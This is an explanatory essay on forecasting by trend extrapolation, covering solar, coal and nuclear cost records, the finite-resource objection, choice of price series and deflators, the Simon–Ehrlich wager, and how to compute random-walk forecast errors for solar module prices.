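# Extending long trends in cost and output, and the limits set by finite resources

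## Long cost trends and the objection from finite resources

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a series by assuming that its past rate of change will continue. Economists, engineers and planners use it to forecast fuel prices, machine costs and the yearly output of industries, sometimes over several decades. It works much better for some industries than for others, and critics have long doubted that it can work for mining and drilling, because each ton extracted reduces the remaining stock.

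The costs of coal, nuclear power and solar modules (panels) have changed very differently over the long run, as *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) shows. The inflation-adjusted price of coal in the United States has varied within a factor of about three over some 150 years, with no trend, and was about the same when the paper was written as in 1890. The cost of electricity from newly opened American nuclear plants rose by a factor of two or three over the period of the record. The cost of a watt of solar module capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. That is a fall by a factor of about 2,330, or close to 13 percent a year for 57 years.

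The three records measure different things. The coal figure covers only the fuel that a modern American plant would burn for each kilowatt-hour. The nuclear figure is the cost of power from a plant in the year it opened. The solar figure is the price of the module alone, without installation, and it comes from market-research firms and is not limited to the United States. The records can therefore be used to compare rates of change, but not to determine which source of electricity is cheapest. Farmer and Lafond describe the rise in nuclear costs as worldwide, but Greentech Media's *The problem with comparing learning rates across energy technologies* cites South Korea, where a single utility built reactors in pairs, often several pairs to a site, and costs fell.

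### Why extend a trend, and why not

The argument for extending the solar cost trend is that modules kept getting cheaper for decades, even as the particular inventions behind the decline changed. Someone with no special reason to expect a break should therefore expect the trend to continue. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that each technology has its own history, but they still find the long-run trends fairly consistent from one decade to the next.

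Moore's law, in its general form, is the claim that the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Wright's law, also called the experience curve or learning curve, is the claim that cost falls by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production.

People who assumed that the solar trend would slow have a poor record. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. Costs fell by 15 percent a year. Strictly speaking, the modellers did not offer these numbers as forecasts, though climate policy relies heavily on such models. But solar is a famous success, and Way and colleagues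 put the vast majority of technologies in a group whose real costs have stayed roughly constant. A forecaster who picked a technology at random and assumed its cost would fall as solar's did would usually be wrong.

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) makes the newest case for extending the trend. It finds that module costs and the other costs of building a solar plant have both fallen by about 12 percent a year since 1990. If both continue to follow Moore's law, solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Under Wright's law it will cost $12 to $15, because growth in installations must eventually slow, and cost reductions will slow with it.

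Current prices are well above that. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a survey for the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives a global average of $44 per MWh for new solar plants in 2025. It describes solar costs as beginning to stabilise and projects slower declines up to 2035. Module prices dropped steeply between 2022 and 2025 and then held roughly steady into early 2026, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. But a flat year is weak evidence that the trend has broken. Module prices strayed far from their trend line in the early 2000s and still fell by an average of 10 percent a year between 1980 and 2013.

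None of this answers the objection from finite resources, which dates back at least to 1865. That year, the economist William Stanley Jevons gathered figures on Britain's coal output, the depth of its mines and the cost of working them. Freethink's *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw* quotes his conclusion that "we cannot long continue our present rate of progress." Stuermer and Schwerhoff (2019), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Technological Change and Endogenous Growth*, give a simple modern version: the planet is finite, and nobody can add to the minerals in its crust. Under standard economic theory, this implies that extraction will fall and prices will rise, but they note that the historical trends have run in the opposite direction.

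The objection applies to a practice that Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) describe as common in energy modelling. Modellers take the idea of learning from studies of manufacturing and apply it to oil, gas and coal, so the projected cost of supply falls as cumulative extraction grows. Cumulative production measures practice in both factories and mines, but in a mine it also measures how much of the resource has been removed. A modeller who applies Wright's law to mining is therefore using one number for both practice, which lowers cost, and depletion, which raises it.

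### What makes an industry extractive

An industry is extractive when it draws down a stock that does not renew on any useful timescale and producers tend to take the best parts first. Wheat farming is not extractive, because a field can yield a crop every year. Fishing is not extractive either, as long as the fish population can replace the catch. Solar manufacturing uses up some minerals, but building one panel does not by itself make the next harder to build.

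A small example makes the terms easier to tell apart. After a harvester has passed over a potato field, some potatoes remain in the soil and no more will grow. A neighbour has permission to dig them up and sell them by the bag.

The *extraction cost* is the cost of finding, developing and producing one unit of a resource, excluding the owner's profit from its scarcity. Here it is the time spent prodding the soil and digging for each bag, plus the wear on the spade. It does not include any fee the farmer charges for access because potatoes have become scarce. *Ore grade* is the share of the wanted metal in the mined rock, like the weight of potatoes in a barrow-load of earth. The neighbour will start where potatoes are plentiful, shallow and close to the gate. *Depletion* is the using up of the stock, which pushes the digging towards ground that is poorer, deeper or further away. The *real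 price* is the price adjusted for inflation, so it stays the same if a bag goes from $2 to $4 while all other prices also double.

*Reserves* are the known deposits that someone can extract profitably with present technology at present prices. In the potato field, they are the potatoes that the neighbour has located and can dig up profitably with this spade at today's price. *Resources* are the reserves plus the deposits that are undiscovered or not yet profitable, such as potatoes in an untested corner or too deep to be worth digging up. A better fork or a higher potato price turns some of these other deposits into reserves, although the field contains no more potatoes than before.

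Reserve figures are a poor guide to how much of a mineral is left, because companies look for ore, and prove that it is profitable to mine, only about as far ahead as their business requires. The United States Geological Survey (USGS 2026) therefore describes reserves as a "working inventory" of the mining companies, and gives copper as an example. World copper reserves were about 280 million tons in 1970. Mines have produced about 712 million tons since then, two and a half times that amount, yet reserves stood at 980 million tons in 2024. Resource estimates have also grown, from 1.6 billion tons in 1970, including undiscovered deposits, to about 5 billion in the most recent assessment.

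### A limit on output and a rise in cost

People who raise the objection from finite resources often conflate the claim that output from a finite stock must eventually fall with the claim that the resource must become more expensive to extract before then. Arithmetic shows that output must eventually fall, but not when it will fall or that extraction costs must rise first.

Total production over all time cannot exceed the stock, so yearly output cannot grow or even hold steady for ever. It can shrink for ever, because output that falls by 1 percent each year never adds up to more than 100 times the first year's. This limit gives little indication of when growth must end, as copper shows. The USGS (2026) copper summary puts mine output in 2025 at 23 million tons, identified resources at 1.5 billion tons and undiscovered resources at 3.5 billion tons. Tilton's *On Borrowed Time?* gives a much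 larger stock, all the copper in the earth's crust, which would last 120 million years at the rate of use of the early 2000s. If a stock would last *R* years at constant output, then with output growing by a fraction *g* each year it lasts ln(1 + *gR*) / ln(1 + *g*) years. The table applies this formula to the three stocks, assuming 3 percent growth.

| Copper stock | Years at constant output | Years if output grows 3% a year |
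|---|---|---|
| Reserves (980 million tons) | 43 | 28 |
| Identified and undiscovered resources (5 billion tons) | 217 | 68 |
| All copper in the earth's crust | 120 million | 511 |

The bottom row shows that steady growth of 3 percent would use up every atom of copper in the crust in about five centuries, so anyone who projects such growth without an end date has made a mistake. But the same arithmetic is nearly useless for setting the date, because the result ranges from 28 to 511 years depending on which stock one counts. Reserves are the best measured of the three stocks but the worst choice, since companies keep replenishing them. Most of the copper in the crust, on the other hand, will probably never be worth extracting. Recycling makes the date even harder to estimate, because using a metal does not destroy it, whereas burning coal destroys the fuel.

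How cost changes as the stock shrinks depends on how the deposits vary in quality and on what happens to the tools, and neither can be inferred from the size of the stock. If the leftover potatoes were evenly spread at the same depth, the last bag would cost no more to dig than the first, and output would fall to nothing with no earlier rise in cost. If a few lay near the surface and the rest a metre down, cost would jump while most of the stock was still in the ground, and the neighbour might give up on a field that was nearly full. Output could also fall because people had switched to rice, and then neither the stock nor the cost would be the cause.

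Tilton distinguishes physical depletion, in which the material runs out, from economic depletion, in which getting it becomes too expensive to be worthwhile. Tilton thinks only economic depletion deserves much worry, because the cost of extraction would end demand long before anyone pumped the last barrel of oil. Buyers would also have warning of economic depletion, since real prices would climb persistently and drive them out of one use after another. It need not happen, because better technology can offset poorer deposits.

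So far, improvements in technology have mostly offset the depletion of minerals. Tilton finds that the real prices of most minerals either fell or stayed level over the twentieth century. Farmer and Lafond mention work on more than a hundred minerals in which every real price changed by less than a factor of ten over a century, compared with a factor of 2,330 for solar modules. Way and colleagues call the pattern "running-to-stand-still" because methods of discovery and extraction improve enormously, but the accessible deposits are used up, and the price ends up about where it began.

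That record counts against the view that depletion must by now have made minerals more expensive. It counts equally against forecasts that the price of coal will fall as the price of solar modules has, because a century and a half of better mining has not had that effect. Even a flat coal price affects the cost of electricity. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) concludes that if coal-fired power stations again became cheaper to build, the cost of their electricity would drop for a while and then settle at a level that depends on the price of coal.

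Trend extrapolation owes its good reputation partly to selection. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and tested their forecasting method on 53, having dropped the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall. Those 13 included crude oil, motor gasoline and nuclear electricity. The method therefore succeeded with technologies that were already getting cheaper, which does not directly support a forecast of falling oil costs.

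Still, whether a product is mined or manufactured does not reliably predict whether its cost will fall. Aluminium and titanium both start as ore, yet both stayed among the improving technologies, with titanium's cost falling about 10 percent a year. Refined cane sugar and American corn dropped out of that group, though both come from crops that farmers can grow again every year. Of the three energy records, the one that rose is for nuclear power, which mostly involves construction, while the record for coal, which is mined, stayed flat. Farmer and Lafond name the expense of making power cleaner and safer as one influence on nuclear costs.

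## Choosing between cost, price and output

A forecast about a mineral can start from its extraction cost, market price, scarcity rent or yearly output, and these can move in different directions over the same years. In the potato field, say a bag costs $2 to dig and sells for $5, and the farmer, knowing that potatoes are short, charges the other $3 for access. That $3 is the *scarcity rent*, the gap between a resource's price and its extraction cost that exists because the stock is limited. Once the shallow potatoes run out, a bag costs $4 to dig, but buyers will switch to rice if the price goes above $5, so the farmer has to cut the fee to $1. The extraction cost has doubled, the price has not moved and the rent has fallen by two-thirds. Output may have grown too, if the neighbour has brought two cousins to help dig. Someone who plotted only the price would see no change, while plotting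 only the rent would lead them to think that potatoes had become easier to get.

| Series | What it measures | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction cost | How hard it is to work the deposits now in use | How much is left after them |
| Market price | What buyers give up to get the material | Cartels, price controls and booms; a rise in cost that a fall in rent cancels out |
| Scarcity rent | What owners expect the remaining stock to be worth | Worsening deposits, which can shrink the rent |
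| Output | How much producers supply in a year | Whether geology or demand caused a change |

Forecasters mostly use prices, which Tilton calls the most widely available and reliable of the usual measures. But some price records mainly reflect policy. The Texas Railroad Commission, a state regulator, dictated world oil prices from the 1930s to 1973, and the US Treasury held the price of gold steady from 1934 to 1972, as Jacks (2013) notes in *From Boom to Bust*. A trend fitted to oil prices in those decades partly measures the commission's decisions.

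Scarcity rent is harder to observe, and the nearest substitute is usually the value of reserves still in the ground. Cost and price both leave out damage that producers do not pay for. Tilton's example is a copper smelter whose sulphur dioxide and arsenic harm people downwind. If a new law makes the smelter clean up, the recorded cost of copper will rise even though the ore is the same.

Falling output does not prove that a mineral has become harder to extract, since demand may have dropped instead, as Pretis, Hepburn and colleagues note in *Are we running out of exhaustible resources?* Output can also rise until shortly before a deposit runs out, because producers can speed up extraction.

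### The cost record from 1870 to 1957

Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse's *Scarcity and Growth* (1963) is the classic study of cost. It estimates how much labour and capital American extractive industries, including farming, forestry and fishing as well as mining, used per unit of output between 1870 and 1957. That amount should have risen if depletion had outweighed improvements in technology.

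Labour and capital per unit of extractive output fell by more than half over the period. The fall was a little over half in farming and more than three-quarters in minerals. In forestry, however, unit cost rose by about half, with all of the increase coming before 1920 and a partial decline afterwards. Prices followed a similar pattern, with lumber the only major group whose real price clearly rose. Unit cost therefore rose in forestry even though forests can regrow, and fell most in minerals even though their stock is fixed. Barnett and Morse attributed the falling costs to new technology, discoveries, imports and substitution.

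Cartels and booms distort unit cost less than price. *Natural resource scarcity*, a later update of the Barnett–Morse figures, defends unit cost as the most practical index. But unit cost describes only the deposits that producers are working now, so it may not show when those deposits are nearly exhausted. The Barnett–Morse record also covers only one country and stops before the 1970s, when energy and forest products in the United States became scarcer. *Measuring natural resource scarcity* compares three indexes, follows the relative prices of extractive products to 1973, and concludes that the data alone cannot settle whether scarcity was increasing.

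### Which inflation index

A forecaster calculates a real price by dividing the price in dollars by an index of general prices, called the deflator. An error in the deflator causes an error in the real price, and even a small yearly error becomes large over a century.

Standard price indexes tend to overstate inflation, partly because they do not fully allow for improvements in quality. If a new television costs 10 percent more than the old model but is 10 percent better, buyers are no worse off, though an index may record a price rise. But a ton of refined copper is much the same product as it was in 1870, so dividing its price by an index that rises too fast makes copper look cheaper than it has become.

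Svedberg and Tilton (2003) corrected the deflator used to calculate real copper prices going back to 1870. With the usual deflator, the real price had a statistically significant downward trend. With a corrected deflator, the trend was flat or significantly upward, depending on the size of the correction. This weakens one of the optimists' better cases, because copper is a standard example of a metal that technology has kept cheap.

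Cuddington (2010), in *Long-term trends in the Real real prices of primary commodities*, offers a shortcut that corrects published trends without going back to the data. The growth rate of a real price is the growth rate of the dollar price minus inflation, so if the index overstates inflation by some amount each year, the forecaster adds that amount to the published trend:

corrected trend = published trend + yearly overstatement of inflation

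Suppose a metal's real price appears to have halved over 130 years, a fall of about 0.5 percent a year. If the price index overstated inflation by 1 percentage point a year, the real price actually rose by about 0.5 percent a year, or about 80 percent over the whole period.

Switching from one standard price index to another will not reveal this problem, because they may all overstate inflation. Jacks deflates by American consumer prices and reports that the results barely change with the GDP deflator, producer prices or manufacturing prices.

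Even a perfect deflator might not show whether copper's real price has risen or fallen over the long run. Cuddington shows that if price shocks have lasting effects, it is difficult to distinguish the long-run trend from zero. Svedberg and Tilton (2011) accept this in their reply but maintain that correcting the deflator is still worthwhile. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that copper's real price since 1870 has no well-established direction, which is a weaker claim than that it has stayed constant.

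### Prices in hours of work

Some writers avoid the deflator by dividing the dollar price of a good by an hourly wage in the same year. If copper costs $4 a pound and a worker earns $20 an hour, buying a pound of copper takes 12 minutes of work. General inflation raises both the price and the wage and cancels out, so the Svedberg–Tilton correction does not affect this measure.

Prices measured in hours of work fall faster than real prices whenever real wages are growing. If copper's real price stays level for 50 years while real wages grow by 1.5 percent a year, the working time needed to buy a pound of copper falls by more than half. This can happen without any improvement in copper mining, since wages may have grown because factories and offices became more productive.

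Cutting someone's hair takes a barber about as long as it did a century ago, and barbers' pay has risen with other people's. Haircuts have therefore become more expensive in real terms, but customers still work roughly as long to pay for one. Measured in hours of work, a product looks cheaper if the productivity of making it improves somewhat while wages rise, even if its real price is going up.

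The number of hours someone must work to buy a mineral is a good measure of whether they can afford it, but a poor measure of depletion. The result also depends on whose wage the forecaster uses. At the same world price, a mineral can become cheaper for a worker in a fast-growing economy and more expensive for one whose pay has stopped rising.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who had warned of shortages in *The Population Bomb* (1968), to bet on the prices of raw materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) describes the terms. On paper, Ehrlich's side bought $200 worth of each metal on 29 September 1980, for a total of $1,000. Ten years later the two sides would value the same quantities again, adjusting for inflation. Simon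 would pay the difference if the metals were worth more, and Ehrlich would pay it if they were worth less.

The real prices of all five metals fell. Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07 because the basket had lost about 58 percent of its real value. The result became a standard anecdote in textbooks and opinion columns, which often cite it as proof that people need not worry about scarcity.

The outcome of the bet depended heavily on its end date. Litowitz and colleagues cite the investor Jeremy Grantham, who found that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run until 2011. By 2024 prices had shifted back in Simon's favour. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) finds that only copper and chromium were more expensive than in 1980, although the tungsten figures stop in 2019.

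In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran the bet from every possible start year in data covering 1900 to 2008. They put equal sums into the same five metals each time and adjusted the prices with the consumer price index. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent, and 59.5 percent of the 84 bets lasting 25 years. The decade the two men actually bet on was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich.

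A later simulation by Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski gave almost the same odds. Simon would win 37 percent of the time if he and Ehrlich could repeat the bet many times, according to the blog post *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022). Emmett and Grabowski's own paper, *Better lucky than good* (2022), treats the wager as an investment and concludes that Ehrlich should win more often than not with a carefully built portfolio.

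These odds support Ehrlich less than they seem to. The 99 ten-year windows overlap, and the record contains only ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier count that used one bet per decade of the twentieth century. Simon won five of the ten by large margins, and would also have won a single bet over the whole century. The data in *Luck or skill?* also end in a commodity boom, and Ehrlich's side had its best return in the ten years to 2008. The reruns do show that one ten-year bet on five metals is very weak evidence about scarcity, whoever wins it.

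### What the long price records show

Pretis and colleagues studied a larger set of 48 minerals from 1957 to 2015, with prices adjusted by the GDP deflator. For each mineral, they tested whether the average yearly change in price differed from zero, using methods that limit the influence of errors and unusual years. For almost all of them, it did not. The exception was thallium, a minor metal whose price rose in the early 1990s after American production shut down. Output of most of the minerals grew, and reserves grew with it, remaining at a median of about 50 years' production.

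Pretis and colleagues found no detectable trend in mineral prices, but such trends are hard to detect. If a metal's price typically moves by 20 percent from one year to the next, 58 years of data determine its average yearly change only to within about 5 percentage points either way. A price that doubled over the period, a rise of 1.2 percent a year, could easily show no detectable trend. They reply that their methods did detect growth in output, but output usually moves more smoothly than price. Their stronger evidence comes from pooling all 48 minerals, which narrows the uncertainty. The pooled price trend was slightly upward but still not statistically significant.

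If the deflator overstated inflation by half a percentage point a year, an inflation-adjusted price that looks flat from 1957 to 2015 actually rose by about a third.

Jacks's series is longer and includes oil, gas, coal, crops and livestock products. Jacks separates the long-run trend from cycles lasting 20 to 70 years, so that a boom at the end of the data is not mistaken for a lasting rise. Jacks's (2024) update of *From boom to bust* extends the series to 2023 and covers 42 commodities, weighting each by the value of its production in 1975.

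| Start year | Rise in real prices to 2015 (40 commodities) | Rise to 2023 (42 commodities) | Yearly rate to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 23% | 41% | 0.28% |
| 1950 | 34% | 47% | 0.53% |
| 1975 | 6% | 16% | 0.31% |

The choice of weights affects the result more than the extra eight years of data do. In an earlier edition, Jacks found that prices had risen 245 percent since 1900 when commodities were weighted by their production in 2011. Jacks distrusts that figure because 2011 weights favor the commodities whose prices had risen most by then. Equal weights have the opposite fault, since they give rye as much influence as petroleum.

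The price trend also depends on which commodities are included. Oil, natural gas and precious metals have become more expensive since 1900, while grains and crops such as coffee and cotton have become cheaper. The price of copper has risen since 1950, but the prices of aluminium, iron ore, lead and zinc have fallen over the long run. This helps to explain why a 2002 study by Cashin and McDermott, whose index had 18 commodities and no energy, found that real commodity prices had fallen by about 1 percent a year since the mid-nineteenth century.

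A long fall in prices may also not have been steady. Cuddington, Ludema and Jayasuriya (2002), in *Prebisch-Singer Redux*, argue that real commodity prices dropped abruptly, most probably once, in 1921. A straight line fitted to prices from before and after a single drop slopes downward, so a forecaster who extends it projects further decline even though the fall ended decades earlier.

The start date can change whether prices appear to have risen or fallen, even within one dataset. Jacks's long-run trend rises from 1975 to 2023, but Kirchner, using the same series extended to 2024, finds the 42-commodity index below its 1980 level. The two findings are compatible because prices were high in 1980, and Kirchner compares actual prices while Jacks compares the underlying trend.

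These disagreements are mostly about whether real prices have risen or fallen slightly. All of Jacks's yearly rates in the table are below 1 percent, so the choice of series can affect whether a mineral looks scarcer or more plentiful. But none of the broad price records shows a fall close to that of solar module prices.

### A procedure for choosing a series

1. Write down the quantity that the decision depends on. A mine's engineers need extraction cost, a buyer of copper needs the market price, and a port authority needs output. Hours of work suit a question about living standards.
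2. Plot at least one other series beside it. If the price is flat while extraction cost rises, the rent is shrinking and the flat price may not last.
3. Mark the years in which a government or cartel set the price, and fit the trend with and without them.
4. For a real price, repeat the calculation with a second deflator. Then add 0.5 and 1 percentage point to the yearly trend, in case both deflators overstate inflation. If the sign changes, report that the direction is unknown.
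5. Choose a window as long as the forecast and calculate the change from every possible start year. Report the whole range, and say how many of the windows do not overlap.
6. If the series is an index, choose the commodities and weights before looking at the result, then try another reasonable set.

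## Fitting a cost trend and calculating its error

A forecaster can describe the trend in a chosen series by the average yearly change in cost and the typical size of departures from that average. These two numbers and the length of the record also determine how wide the forecast range should be.

### Moore's law and Wright's law as formulas

Moore's law makes cost an exponential function of time:

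cost in year *t* = starting cost × e^(μt)

Here μ, the *drift*, is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. For small changes it is close to the percentage change. For example, a drift of −0.10 means cost falls by 9.5 percent a year. Forecasters work in logarithms because a constant percentage fall then becomes a straight line, and a drop from $10 to $5 counts as much as a drop from $1 to 50 cents.

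Wright's law, which goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplanes, puts cumulative production in place of time:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^ω

The exponent ω is negative if cost falls as production accumulates. Engineers usually convert it into a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production:

learning rate = 1 − 2^ω

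Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated an exponent of −0.38 for solar modules, which gives a learning rate of 23 percent. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses the same conversion to project the cost of fusion plant parts such as magnets. Nobody has yet built fusion plants in series, so forecasters have to borrow the learning rate from other industries.

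The two laws give the same forecast as long as cumulative production grows at a constant rate. If its logarithm rises by *r* each year, Wright's law implies a drift of

μ = ωr

For solar modules, *r* was 0.318. Multiplying this by −0.38 gives −0.121, the same drift that Lafond and colleagues measured directly. The table converts their estimates for four products into percentages.

| Product | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth of cumulative production | Learning rate |
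|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 44% |
| Solar modules | 11% | 37% | 23% |
| Isopropyl alcohol | 4% | 2% | 69% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 5% |

Isopropyl alcohol and wind turbines both became about 4 percent cheaper each year, but the learning rate was 69 percent for the alcohol and 5 percent for the turbines. At its observed growth rate, cumulative production of the alcohol would take 30 years to double, while cumulative production of wind turbines doubled about every two years. A high learning rate therefore does not mean that a product is getting cheaper quickly.

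Learning rates for slow-growing products are also less reliable, because records rarely go back to the first unit. Lafond and colleagues estimate the missing production by dividing the first recorded year's output by its growth rate. If output was 100 tons in the first recorded year and grows by 5 percent annually, the estimate of earlier production is 2,000 tons. With growth of 1 percent, it is 10,000 tons. A larger estimate makes cumulative production appear to grow more slowly, which raises the estimated learning rate.

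Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production growth slows. If *r* for solar modules dropped from 0.318 to 0.10 and stayed there for 20 years, modules would become 91 percent cheaper under Moore's law but only 53 percent cheaper under Wright's law, which would leave them about five times as expensive as Moore's law implies. Way and colleagues describe the production of successful products as following an S-curve, in which decades of exponential growth taper off as the market fills, so all such products eventually reach a slowdown. Even if factories kept their yearly output steady, each doubling of cumulative production would take twice as long as the one before.

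Subsidising solar panels now would lower their later cost under Wright's law, in which cost falls as cumulative production grows, but not under Moore's law, in which cost falls at the same rate however many panels people buy. Lafond and colleagues regard the correlation between cost and cumulative production as well established, but not the claim that more production causes lower costs, because lower prices also lead people to buy more.

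### Lasting shocks and passing errors

Many shocks to cost have lasting effects. If engineers learn to cut silicon into thinner wafers, they keep that knowledge, and later improvements start from the new, lower cost. The obvious way to fit a trend, drawing the straight line that passes closest to the logarithms of all the past costs, instead treats each year's departure from the line as a temporary error. That assumption suits a shock such as a month-long strike at a factory, which might raise the price for a year before it returns to the line.

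A random walk with drift allows for lasting shocks. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by the drift plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The forecast therefore starts from the latest cost, even if that cost is above or below the fitted line. Suppose the line falls by 10 percent a year and passes through $1.00 this year, but the actual cost is $1.30. Extending the line gives a forecast of $0.90 for next year, a drop of 31 percent from the actual cost. The random walk gives $1.17, a drop of 10 percent.

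Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran into this problem in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* when they forecast solar electricity costs from data ending in 2009. Costs had recently risen above the line, partly because materials had become more expensive, so the forecast began with a sharp drop back to it. Solar costs did fall steeply in the 2010s, so the line was a reasonable guide in that case. Over many technologies, though, Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially a few years ahead.

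The random walk also represents uncertainty more realistically. Its shocks accumulate, so the forecast range widens with every year. If errors were temporary and the forecaster knew the slope of the trend line, a forecast for 30 years ahead would be as certain as one for next year, which is hard to believe.

The statistical evidence for the random walk is good but not conclusive, because most cost series are too short for the standard tests of whether shocks last. The model also doesn't suit every product. Way and colleagues find it a useful approximation for oil and gas prices over about a decade, but over longer periods those prices tend to return towards their average. The researchers therefore use a different model to forecast fuel prices.

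### The variance of the forecast error

A spreadsheet is enough to estimate the model. Suppose a product costs $100, $80, $88 and $70 in four successive years. The changes in the logarithm of the price are −0.22, +0.10 and −0.23. Their average, −0.12, is the drift, and their standard deviation, 0.19, is the yearly volatility *K*. The middle prices affect *K* but not the drift, which depends only on the first and last prices (ln(70/100)/3 is also −0.12). An unusual price in the first or last year therefore distorts the whole forecast.

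To forecast *τ* years ahead, the forecaster adds *τ* times the estimated drift to the current logarithm of cost. New shocks will push the cost away from this path. Each year's shock has a variance of K², and the variances of independent shocks add, so *τ* years of shocks contribute K²τ to the variance of the forecast error.

The estimated drift will also be slightly wrong, because it is an average of *m* past changes that each contained a shock. An average of *m* independent shocks has a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats the error in the drift every year for *τ* years, which multiplies the variance by τ², so this source contributes K²τ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the contributions add:

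variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

At short horizons, new shocks cause most of the forecast error, and its standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. When the horizon is longer than the record, error in the estimated drift causes most of it, and the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to the horizon. A long record therefore greatly reduces the error of distant forecasts. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the standard deviation is 10 times *K* with five past changes and 5.7 times *K* with 33.

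The forecaster also has to estimate *K*, and a few changes don't give a good estimate. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by multiplying the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated *K*, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). That doubles it when *m* is 5 but adds only 7 percent when *m* is 33.

### Solar modules, forecast from 2013

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to 34 yearly prices of solar modules, which give 33 changes. The price in 2013 was $0.82 a watt, the drift was −0.10 and *K* was 0.15. That is more volatile than usual, since their fit across technologies implies a *K* of about 0.10 for a product with this drift. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the simple model gives:

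- Median price: 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15
- Standard deviation of the logarithm: 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) = 0.76
- 95 percent range: from 0.15 ÷ e^(1.96 × 0.76) to 0.15 × e^(1.96 × 0.76), or about $0.03 to $0.67

All these prices are in 2013 dollars. For modules to be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013, the price would have to be 2.2 standard deviations above the forecast, which has a probability of about 1.3 percent.

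Farmer and Lafond put the probability at about 5 percent, because they allow for autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's shock to carry over into the next. If a disappointing year makes another one likelier, bad years cluster instead of cancelling out. In their model each year's change includes a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, and the variance becomes

K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

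For a long record and a distant forecast horizon, multiplying the simple variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) is a close enough approximation. The values in the table were calculated with the full formula.

| θ | Where the value comes from | 95% range for 2030 | Chance of no fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent shocks | $0.03 to $0.67 | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | Average of direct estimates for many technologies | $0.03 to $0.90 | 3% |
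| 0.63 | Best match to the errors of past forecasts | $0.02 to $1.13 | 5% |

The 5 percent chance of no fall is based more on data from other technologies than on solar's own price record, which gives a θ of only 0.05. Using that estimate would lower the chance to below 2 percent. Farmer and Lafond prefer the value shared across technologies because a single series is too short to estimate θ reliably. The shared value is also higher, which makes the forecast more cautious.

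The $0.15 is a median, so the price is equally likely to end up above or below it. The mean is higher, about $0.26 with the largest θ, because a price can end up a dollar above the median but not a dollar below it. Someone adding up expected spending over many years needs the mean.

For 2026 the same calculation gives a median of $0.22 a watt and a 95 percent range of $0.04 to $1.21. *Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026) reports prices of $0.11 a watt in China, $0.14 to $0.25 in India and $0.30 in the United States. If general prices have risen by about 40 percent since 2013, these are roughly $0.08, $0.10 to $0.18 and $0.21 in 2013 dollars. All are below the median but within the range, and the median forecast does not reach the Chinese price until about 2036. The median for 2025 was $0.25. Module prices were probably below it in most markets, since they held roughly steady from 2025 into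 early 2026.

None of these prices is quite comparable with the average selling price in the original series. Tariffs inflate the American price. Casey (2026), in *Price of US solar module imports up more than 40%*, covers the jump in import prices after the latest round of tariffs. *US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules* (2026) puts American prices above $0.40/W by December. The Chinese price may be too low, because manufacturers worldwide still have too much capacity and may be selling for less than they can sustain.

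Prices were also rising in several other markets late in 2026. In Europe they rose in October after two months of falls (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October*). With a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15, modules would become more expensive in about one year in four even with no change in the long-run trend.

### Hindcasts

A hindcast is a forecast made from a past date, using only the data available then, and compared with what followed. This is a much harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because a formula with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any past data.

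Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts to compare six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. For each past date, they fitted every formula to the earlier data and measured how far its forecasts missed the later costs. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was a close second. A formula that used yearly instead of cumulative production did worse at short horizons, and one that used both did worse at long horizons. Another, which combined Wright's and Moore's laws, fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

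Errors grew with the forecast horizon under all the formulas. The square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 a year, so the error grew at an increasing rate. But differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas. A forecaster therefore has more to gain from finding out how erratic a technology's costs have been than from choosing between Moore's law and Wright's.

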